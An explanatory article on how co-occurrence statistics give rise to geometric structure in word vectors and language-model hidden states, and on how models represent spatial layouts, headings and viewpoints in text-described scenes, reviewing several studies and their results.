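Imagine a table with a row and a column for every word. Let *P*ᵢ be the probability of word *i*, and *P*ᵢⱼ the probability that two words from the same short stretch of text are *i* and *j*. If the words had nothing to do with each other, *P*ᵢⱼ would equal *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ. Each entry in the table divides the difference between these two numbers by their average:

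*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ).

If "ski" and "December" occur together three times as often as chance predicts, their entry is (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. An entry of 0 means two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts.

Programs such as word2vec learn word vectors whose dot products match the entries of this table as closely as possible. With 25,000 words, the table has 625 million entries. Vectors of a few hundred numbers cannot reproduce them all, so they capture only the table's strongest patterns. Each pattern is an eigenvector, a list with one number per word that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor, or eigenvalue, is the pattern's strength. A word's coordinate along a pattern is its number in that list times the square root of the strength.

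Karkada and colleagues then assume that

*P*ᵢⱼ = *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ × *C*(distance between *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ),

where *x*ᵢ is the position of word *i*, such as 4 for April or a latitude and longitude for Paris. The function *C* is the same for every pair, so January and February exceed chance by the same factor as June and July. The table entries then depend only on distance too.

### A case with four seasons

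Suppose a season's entry is 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with its opposite.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Take the list (1, 0, −1, 0), in the same order. Multiplying the spring row by it gives 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.8. The other rows give 0, −0.8 and 0, so the result is the original list times 0.8. The table has four such patterns:

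| Pattern | Strength |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 |

The strongest pattern gives every season the same number, so it does not distinguish them. The two patterns of strength 0.8 are a cosine wave and a sine wave, each sampled once per season. Together they place the seasons at the corners of a square in calendar order, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), up to a common scale. The weakest pattern raises spring and autumn and lowers summer and winter, which bends the square into a saddle.

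The order comes entirely from the difference between 0.5 and 0.2. If every pair of different seasons had an entry of 0.4, the last three patterns would all have a strength of 0.6, and each season would be equally far from the other three.

### From seasons to years and coordinates

With twelve months, the waves that complete one cycle a year put the months on a circle. Faster waves add further bends. How much each wave matters depends on *C*. In Wikipedia, the entries for months and years fall off roughly exponentially with distance, as e^(−*d*/σ), and a wave of frequency *k* then has the size

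√(2σ / (1 + σ²*k*²)).

Slow waves are therefore the largest, and short vectors keep them and drop the fast ones.

Years do not wrap around, since 1700 is not next to 2020. The slowest wave rises through most of the period, and the next slowest is low in the middle and high at both ends, or the reverse. Plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe-shaped curve. For places, the waves run in two directions, as on a map.

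The theory also explains why linear probes can read off dates and coordinates. If a position *x* runs from −1 to 1, then

*x* = (2/π)(sin π*x* − ½ sin 2π*x* + ⅓ sin 3π*x* − …).

The vectors contain these sines, so a probe only has to find the weights. The first sine accounts for about 61% of the variation in *x*, and the first five for about 89%. Karkada and colleagues prove that with *r* patterns, the squared error eventually shrinks at least as fast as 1/*r* for a line and 1/√*r* for a map. Halving the squared error may therefore take twice as many patterns for a line and four times as many for a map.

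### How well real text fits

In word vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, the months form a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 form the predicted curve. "May" is out of place because it is also a verb, and the curve has kinks at the two world wars because many articles discuss them.

Hidden states in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, have similar shapes. After the words "The month of the year is", the hidden state for "May" moves towards its proper place on the circle from layer to layer, which a static vector cannot do. But Gemma receives years as separate digits, and its hidden states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble each other more than the theory predicts. The comparison for American states is looser. Karkada and colleagues chose the two constants in their prediction by eye and left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which tracked whether a state's name has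 two tokens.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the test for months on a smaller sample of Wikipedia and measured the fit. A table that used only the distance between months explained 87% of the variation in the real table. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months. Neighbouring months were typically 31° apart, compared with 30° on a perfect circle.

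The same mathematics works for other shapes. Storan and colleagues predicted the arrangement of the major and minor chords in Bach's chorales with a cosine of 0.98. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) had found stars and other celestial objects arranged on a sphere inside language models, and raised the question of whether co-occurrence could explain it. Storan and colleagues tested this using word statistics from only four astronomy books, which placed the objects on the true celestial sphere with an average cosine of 0.55. This fit is much weaker, but it is about what the theory predicts for so little text.

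### Removing the pairs of months

The circle of months does not come only from sentences such as "open from June to August". Karkada and colleagues tested this by editing the table, setting *P*ᵢⱼ to *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ for every pair of months, so that all those entries became 0. They then computed vectors of 1,000 numbers for the 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the values those entries had before the edit. The paper's abstract describes removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but that would also have changed how often months occur near other words.

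Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects many words. "Ski" is more common in text about winter, and "beach" in text about summer. Suppose the table has no entries for pairs of seasons but has entries pairing each season with "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest". Winter's entries might be (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0), spring's (0, 0.5, 0, −0.5) and summer's (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). Winter is then a distance of 1 from spring and 1.41 from summer, so the order of the seasons can still be recovered from their relations to other words.

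In the mathematical version, each word *i* has a favourite time *t*ᵢ, and its probability at time *t* is

*P*ᵢ(1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)),

where *g* is largest at 0. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

*P*ᵢⱼ = *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ(1 + *K*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)),

where *K* measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. Dependence on distance alone is now a consequence of the model, where before it was an assumption. The strength of the yearly wave grows with the number of seasonal words, while erasing the pairs of months changes only 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the change hardly affects the strongest patterns.

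A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Karkada and colleagues built a table from only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again erasing the entries for pairs of months, and recovered the months in order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the order was lost. The circle of months therefore depends on the other words being seasonal.

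### Patterns in number tokens

The theory also covers number lines, although Karkada and colleagues tested it on years, not on numbers in general. If 40 appears near 38 more often than near 900, and the rate depends only on the difference between the two numbers, the same derivation places numbers along a curved line. But numbers also have digits, which models represent on circles.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied where these circles come from. They found that the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The patterns appeared in every language model and set of static vectors they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text.

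A repeating pattern does not guarantee that a probe can recover the digits. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million weights on altered versions of the same text, then tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's last digit from its vector. They scored the probe on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Change to the training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
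| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in each passage | 77 |
| At most one number in each passage | 45 |
| Numbers swapped between passages | 29 |
| Numbers redrawn at random with the same frequencies | About 0 |

The repeating patterns remained after every change to the training text. Frequencies alone can produce them, but information about the last digit requires numbers to occur in their proper contexts. The model architecture matters too. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had an even stronger pattern of period 10 after training on the unaltered text, but the probe still did no better than chance.

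Fu and colleagues changed the text and retrained the models, so their experiment is better evidence about causes than a resemblance between predicted and actual shapes. Karkada and colleagues proved their results for word vectors and did not retrain a language model, so co-occurrence is a likely but unproven explanation for the circles and curves in Gemma.

### Whether a statistical origin makes a map an artefact

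Barenholtz suggests that language models may get their apparent maps from how words relate to one another, without a model of the world. Static word vectors for eastern places tend to be close to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while vectors for western places tend to be close to those for "UCLA" and "Purdue". Vectors for southern places are close to the one for "dengue". A place's closeness to a single word can correlate with its latitude or longitude at up to 0.45. When Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's hidden states everything that static vectors could predict, the R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing random directions that carried as much variation hardly changed the R².

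One can accept all of this and still ask why "dengue" occurs near the names of southern places. It does so because the disease is common in the tropics and people write about where it occurs. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this reply into a mathematical argument:

1. The world is a series of events, and each kind of data, such as text or images, records them.
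2. If every event has exactly one record and every record exactly one event, two records occur together as often as the two events do.
3. Certain learning methods produce vectors whose dot products match these rates, up to a constant.
4. So models trained on text and on images should arrive at the same arrangement, which is also that of the events.

Huh and colleagues found roughly the same layout of colours in language models as in a table of which colours occur together in photographs, and both layouts resembled the way people perceive colours.

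Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the second premise does not hold for ordinary text. A sentence leaves out most of what happened, and many sentences can describe the same event. They measured only partial agreement between language and vision models, with a score of 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether that counts as strong or weak.

*Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that which cities occur together in *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit* predicts their longitude and latitude in the fictional Middle Earth. The statistics thus reflect the layout that the author describes. For real places, this is usually close to the actual layout, because most writers describe the world more or less correctly. Where writers describe it incorrectly, or write far more about some things than others, the vectors will be distorted, as they are around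 the world wars.

A pattern can fairly be called an artefact if it would appear whatever the numbers or places were like. The repeating patterns in number vectors come close to this, since they remain even after the link between numbers and their contexts is removed. The circle of months, by contrast, depends on the use of many words varying with the seasons, which happens because weather, holidays and harvests do. Its origin in word statistics is therefore no reason to deny that it carries information about the year.

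Language may shape people's mental maps too. In *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022) asked 43 Italian students which of two Italian cities lies further north. They also gave each city a "linguistic latitude", based on whether its static word vector is closer to the vector for "north" or "south". True latitudes predicted the students' accuracy better, but linguistic latitudes predicted their response times slightly better. If a map isn't genuine because it was learned from word statistics, some of people's knowledge of geography might not be genuine either.

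### Where a map comes from and whether a model uses it

Even an accurate map inside a model may play no part in its answers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues against Huh and colleagues that agreement between models does not settle what their vectors represent, and suggests looking at the tasks in which models use those vectors. For example, a direction that tracks latitude will also track words about climate, and only its effects on the model's answers could show which of the two matters.

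A model does not necessarily use the structures it learns from word statistics. Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months but answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the word "August" in every part of the network they examined. At the end of the question, where the model works out the answer, they could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18. Similarly, *Sky sphere representation in language models* leaves open what role the spherical map of the sky in models' hidden states plays. The models can state the coordinates of celestial objects much more accurately than this map encodes them, so they probably get those coordinates from somewhere else.

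In other cases, a model does use geometry of this kind. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks using a curve with the same sort of ripples as the curve for years.

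## Spatial relations in described scenes

When a prompt describes an invented room, a model cannot recall the layout the way it might recall that Vienna lies east of Prague. It has to infer the layout from the description or find a shortcut in the wording.

### A row of four objects

Suppose a prompt describes a lamp to the left of a book, the book to the left of a cup, and the cup to the left of a vase. Reversing the first relation puts the book to the right of the lamp, and chaining all three puts the lamp to the left of the vase.

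Changing viewpoint means working out how the row looks from somewhere else. Someone facing the row from the other side of the table will see the lamp at the right-hand end. "Left" and "right" in this sense depend on which way the viewer is facing, but fixed directions such as north do not. If the lamp is west of the vase, it stays west of the vase wherever the viewer stands. A model converting between the two systems has to track the viewer's heading, because west is on a person's left when they face north and on their right when they face south.

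A model could answer "Is the lamp to the left or right of the vase?" without doing any of this. It might answer as if descriptions always name objects from left to right, or it might answer with whichever of "left" and "right" occurs more often in the prompt. The table shows the answers these shortcuts give for three descriptions of the same row. The correct answer is always "left".

| Description | Order of mention | More frequent word |
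|---|---|---|
| Lamp left of book, book left of cup, cup left of vase | Left | Left |
| Cup left of vase, lamp left of book, book left of cup | Right | Left |
| Lamp left of book, cup right of book, vase right of cup | Left | Right |

Shuffling the statements defeats the order-of-mention shortcut, and reversing two of the relations defeats the word count.

A tally that adds up the steps between objects is harder to rule out. If each object stands one step from the object before it, this tally gives the exact answer. For example, two steps to the right and one step up put the last object two to the right of the first and one above it. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, describe each new object relative to a randomly chosen earlier one, so some statements are irrelevant to the two objects in the question. A tally that includes those statements will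 often be wrong, but it should still beat guessing because it also includes the relevant steps. A score above chance on such a test therefore does not rule out this kind of tally.

Even a model that uses no shortcut may not need anything like a picture. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) points out that a model can do much of the reasoning about left and right with an ordered list, as it could when working out who is oldest from a few comparisons of age. This hardly counts against the model when the objects are in a single row, because the description gives only their order. Scenes with two dimensions or a moving viewer are more demanding, because one ordered list cannot represent them.

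### Turning the compass

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) ran an early test of whether models know how directions relate to each other. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 small grids of zeros, each containing a single 1 and labelled with its position, such as "northeast" for the top right corner. The model then had to label a new grid.

GPT-3 might have learned from web pages that north is at the top, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated all the labels together by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. After a 90-degree clockwise rotation, a 1 on the right is "north" and a 1 at the bottom is "east", so a model that applies the rotation consistently should call a 1 on the left "south". As a control, they also assigned the labels at random, so that there was no rotation to apply.

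In the most relevant version, the examples covered only one part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast, and the questions covered another, such as south, west and southwest. GPT-3 got 30% right with the normal labels, 29% with the turned ones and 8% with the random ones. Guessing among the eight directions would give 13%. The GPT-2 models scored 10% to 14% with both normal and turned labels.

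GPT-3 did equally well with rotated labels, so it was not just recalling that north is at the top. The examples never used the word "south", so GPT-3 must have learned its relation to "north" in pretraining. But GPT-3 was wrong about 70% of the time, even though Patel and Pavlick accepted part of a name as correct. Stricter scoring lowered accuracy but showed the same pattern. South, west and southwest are also the exact opposites of the three directions in the examples, so a model that knew only which directions are opposites could pass without rotating the whole compass. Showing it only "north" and asking for "east" would have been a better test of rotation.

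### Layouts in hidden states

Later studies looked for the layout in the models' internal representations. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, described objects on a grid with sentences such as "The ball is left of the plane". They shuffled the sentences and randomly chose which object came first in each, so that order of mention could not reveal the layout. After the description, they listed the objects in a fixed order and took the hidden states from that list.

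Their probe is a matrix **B** that turns the hidden states of two objects, **h**ᵢ and **h**ⱼ, into a difference

**δ** = **B**(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ).

They trained **B** so that the length of **δ** reflects how many steps apart the objects are, and its direction reflects how they are related. For example, if the probe places the lamp at (0, 0), the book at (1, 0) and a clock at (1, 1), the step from lamp to book points in the direction for "right of", and the step from book to clock in the direction for "above". The lamp and the clock are further from each other than either is from the book, which is correct because they are two steps apart.

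Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the probe on new layouts and on other structures, such as family trees and metro maps. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe's rank correlation with the true structure peaked at about 0.8 for distance and 0.5 to 0.7 for the type of relation. Both were close to zero in an untrained copy. In OLMo-7B, the scores rose throughout pretraining and had not levelled off by the last saved version, so this information comes from pretraining. The probe did worse with more objects, and with names and wordings that were not in its training data.

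The distance score is better evidence of a layout than the score for type of relation, because it also covers pairs of objects that no sentence mentions together. The type of relation concerns neighbouring objects, and the description states how those are related. A hidden state for "ball" that had merely picked up the words "left of the plane" could therefore produce a fairly good score.

Some evidence suggests that models use the spatial information in their hidden states. When Diego-Simón and colleagues moved the hidden state of the correct object along the direction for a relation, the model's probability of naming that object changed. The strength of the effect probably depends on the relation. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* altered the decoded positions of objects, and this changed the model's answers far more reliably for "left" than for "behind".

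An and colleagues compared three kinds of task: chaining relations between objects, tracking a heading through a series of turns, and tracking a position through a series of moves. The models had to answer immediately with a single token. The table gives the results in English for the chat-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Correct answers | Best R² of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining relations | 49% | 0.37 |
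| Tracking a heading | 28% | About 0 |
| Tracking a position | 62% | 0.40 |

An accuracy of 28% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four compass directions, and the probe did not detect the heading at any layer. The model did better on the two tasks for which its hidden states contained some of the required information.

Llama 3 8B got only 2% to 4% of the English questions right, far below chance, yet its probes for relations and positions scored about as well as Qwen's. The model probably failed to give its answers in the required form, so judging it by accuracy alone would underestimate it.

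An and colleagues also tested whether the model's representations of position and direction affect its output. In the task with moves, they replaced hidden states in the middle layers with states for a different position, and the model's output shifted towards that position. They report that removing the features most responsive to direction lowered accuracy at tracking a heading by 29%. This second result is harder to interpret because the model was barely better than chance to begin with.

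The study covered Chinese and Arabic as well as English. Qwen chained relations about as well in Chinese as in English (48% and 49%) but got only 31% right in Arabic. Spatial information appeared at similar layers in all three languages, but the features that most affected the answers often differed. We would expect more overlap in these features if Qwen used a single layout for every language.

### Failures with viewpoints

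*SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) used scenes that were less artificial. People described photographs of bedrooms, kitchens and other rooms, and the models answered 485 questions about the descriptions. Seven of the eight models in the main results have 7 to 12 billion weights, and the eighth is the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. All eight reasoned in writing before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

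| Model | Stated facts | Positions of objects | Changed viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91 | 75 | 86 |
| OpenPangu 7B | 91 | 66 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90 | 69 | 62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 52 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 | 42 | 34 |

Jiang and colleagues' results show that models are much better at repeating stated facts than at anything that requires working out a position. The results do not really support their claims that changing viewpoint is a key bottleneck and that middle-ranking models score below 40% on it. The models they class as middle-ranking scored 55% to 62%, and four of the eight models did better on changed viewpoints than on ordinary positions.

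The evidence of a problem with body-based descriptions is better. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 89% of the questions about positions correctly when a description used fixed directions, but only 12 of 28 (43%) when it located things relative to an observer or to an object's own left and right. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, even with 28 questions, though the body-based descriptions may also have been more ambiguous.

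In one of the mistakes, a person is lying on their back with their head to the north. Their left hand points east, but models tended to say west, which would be right if the person were standing and facing north. Jiang and colleagues, who call this the "Bed-North" hallucination, don't report how often models made it. They attribute it to "left" often appearing with "west" in text, which is plausible because maps put west on the left.

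They also claim that models do worse when a description fully determines the layout than when it doesn't, and conclude that models cannot combine many relations into one map. But Qwen3-8B, the best model on their computer-generated scenes, did better when the layout was fully determined, by 6 percentage points in two dimensions and 8 in three.

Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, found a much sharper drop. They described 100 simulated homes in eight languages and tested 13 models. Whenever a model recalled more than 40% of the basic facts in a language, its score on viewpoint questions in that language was less than half its recall score. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on basic facts and roughly 25% on viewpoint questions. The drop appeared in every language, so the way English describes space does not explain it.

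However, people did even worse. Native speakers who received the same text and could not take notes scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages, with skipped questions counted as wrong. Pan and colleagues suggest that working memory limits both models and people when a scene is described only in text. For models this is speculative, because they can attend to any part of the prompt at any time. People can imagine another viewpoint despite scoring 0%, so a low score on this test cannot show that models lack the ability.

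On a simpler test, from *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), people got every question right, while most of the models that had to answer immediately scored between 34% and 73%. Each question describes someone who stands in a room, turns several times and sees an object after each turn, and the task is to say what the person sees after the last turn. For example, someone facing a sofa turns right by 90 degrees and sees a lamp, turns right by 90 degrees again and sees a door, then turns left by 180 degrees. The turns add up to zero, so the person is facing the sofa again.

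### Whether the findings conflict

Jiang and colleagues conclude that current models rely heavily on word associations instead of building coherent internal representations of a scene. Diego-Simón and colleagues decoded such representations from a model about the same size as most of those in SpatialText. The two conclusions are mostly about different operations, so they conflict less than they seem to. The successful probes were for fixed relations such as "left of" and "above" on a grid seen from one side, while the clearest behavioural failures involve directions that depend on a body's heading.

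Researchers found little sign of a heading inside the models, which helps to explain the failures. In Qwen2.5-7B, An and colleagues' probe for it failed completely. Yang and colleagues could read the direction and size of each turn from the hidden states more than 99% of the time, which is unsurprising because the text states both. Their probes did much worse at reading which way the person faced afterwards. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was also trained on images, this information became clearer over the first 20 layers and then faded. Attention heads in later layers collected the objects that might be the answer and chose among them, often without matching the object to the heading.

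Models also make mistakes about ordinary positions, even though the probes found information about them. Differences between the scenes probably explain some of this discrepancy. Diego-Simón and colleagues used short, explicit sentences and objects with one-token names, while SpatialText used people's descriptions of furnished rooms. The probe's scores also fell as the number of objects grew. An and colleagues found that spatial information was strongest in the middle layers and much weaker near the output, so some of it may be lost before the model answers. Researchers could test this by probing a model on SpatialText's rooms and checking whether the correct position is still decodable when the model answers incorrectly.

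The prompts also differ. The models in SpatialText wrote out their reasoning, whereas the probes measured what a model had computed after a single pass through the prompt. As with counting, a model that writes down each step does not have to work out everything in one pass.

### Stronger models and written steps

Yang and colleagues tested several models with and without written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of final views each model got right.

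| Model | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 58 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76 | 86 |

Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 50% to 81% on questions with two turns, but lowered it from 56% to 39% on questions with five. Yang and colleagues limited the reasoning to about 1,000 tokens, so the model may have reached this limit on the longer problems. The 97% for Qwen3-VL-32B is not evidence of what a model can learn from text alone, because this model also learned from images.

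The effect of reasoning varied even more in the simulated homes. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on viewpoint questions from 10% to 43%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16 percentage points.

*Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in these studies, on directions for moving around a grid. Suppose a route starts at (0, 0), facing up the grid, and the directions are to go right 2 and forward 1. If "forward" always means up the grid, the route ends at (2, 1). If the directions are body-based, going right includes turning to face right, so the step forward continues in that direction and the route ends at (3, 0). The prompt included one worked example with its reasoning written out.

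Gemini 3 Pro got all the body-based questions right, both when it followed directions and when it wrote them. GPT-4o, a much older model, followed 71% of the two-dimensional routes correctly. When it wrote directions, it got 89% right with fixed directions and 67% with body-based ones. For the open model Qwen2.5-72B, the corresponding figures were 100% and 47%. In their written reasoning, these models often worked out the new heading correctly but went back to the fixed axes of the grid at the next step. One model correctly wrote that lower values of *x* were on its right, then placed objects with lower values on its left.

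Gemini 3 Pro also handled much longer routes, fractional steps and turns that did not line up with the grid. It could hardly have memorised answers to all of these, so the ability holds for unfamiliar values. Its answers also reflected the difference between fixed and body-based directions. Sidhu and Hockenmaier accept this as spatial understanding, though they suspect the model had seen similar problems in training, perhaps as mathematics. Coordinates make the task partly arithmetic, since a model can write down a heading and add each step to a running position, but a person following the same instructions on paper would do much the same.

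It is less clear that the ability comes from predicting text. Sidhu and Hockenmaier trained Flan-T5, a model with fewer than a billion weights, on 3,000 examples of each task. It then followed 80% of the two-dimensional body-based routes correctly and wrote correct directions for 95%, better than GPT-4o on both tasks. A developer could therefore get a high score with a modest amount of targeted training, and outside researchers do not know what Gemini's training included.

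Gemini 3 Pro did much worse when Sidhu and Hockenmaier combined the tasks. It had to follow a route, pick out two structures from a single list of blocks, and describe where one stood relative to the other from its final position. The overlap between its spatial terms and the correct ones was only 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. It sometimes mixed up similar shapes or confused "in front of" with "behind".
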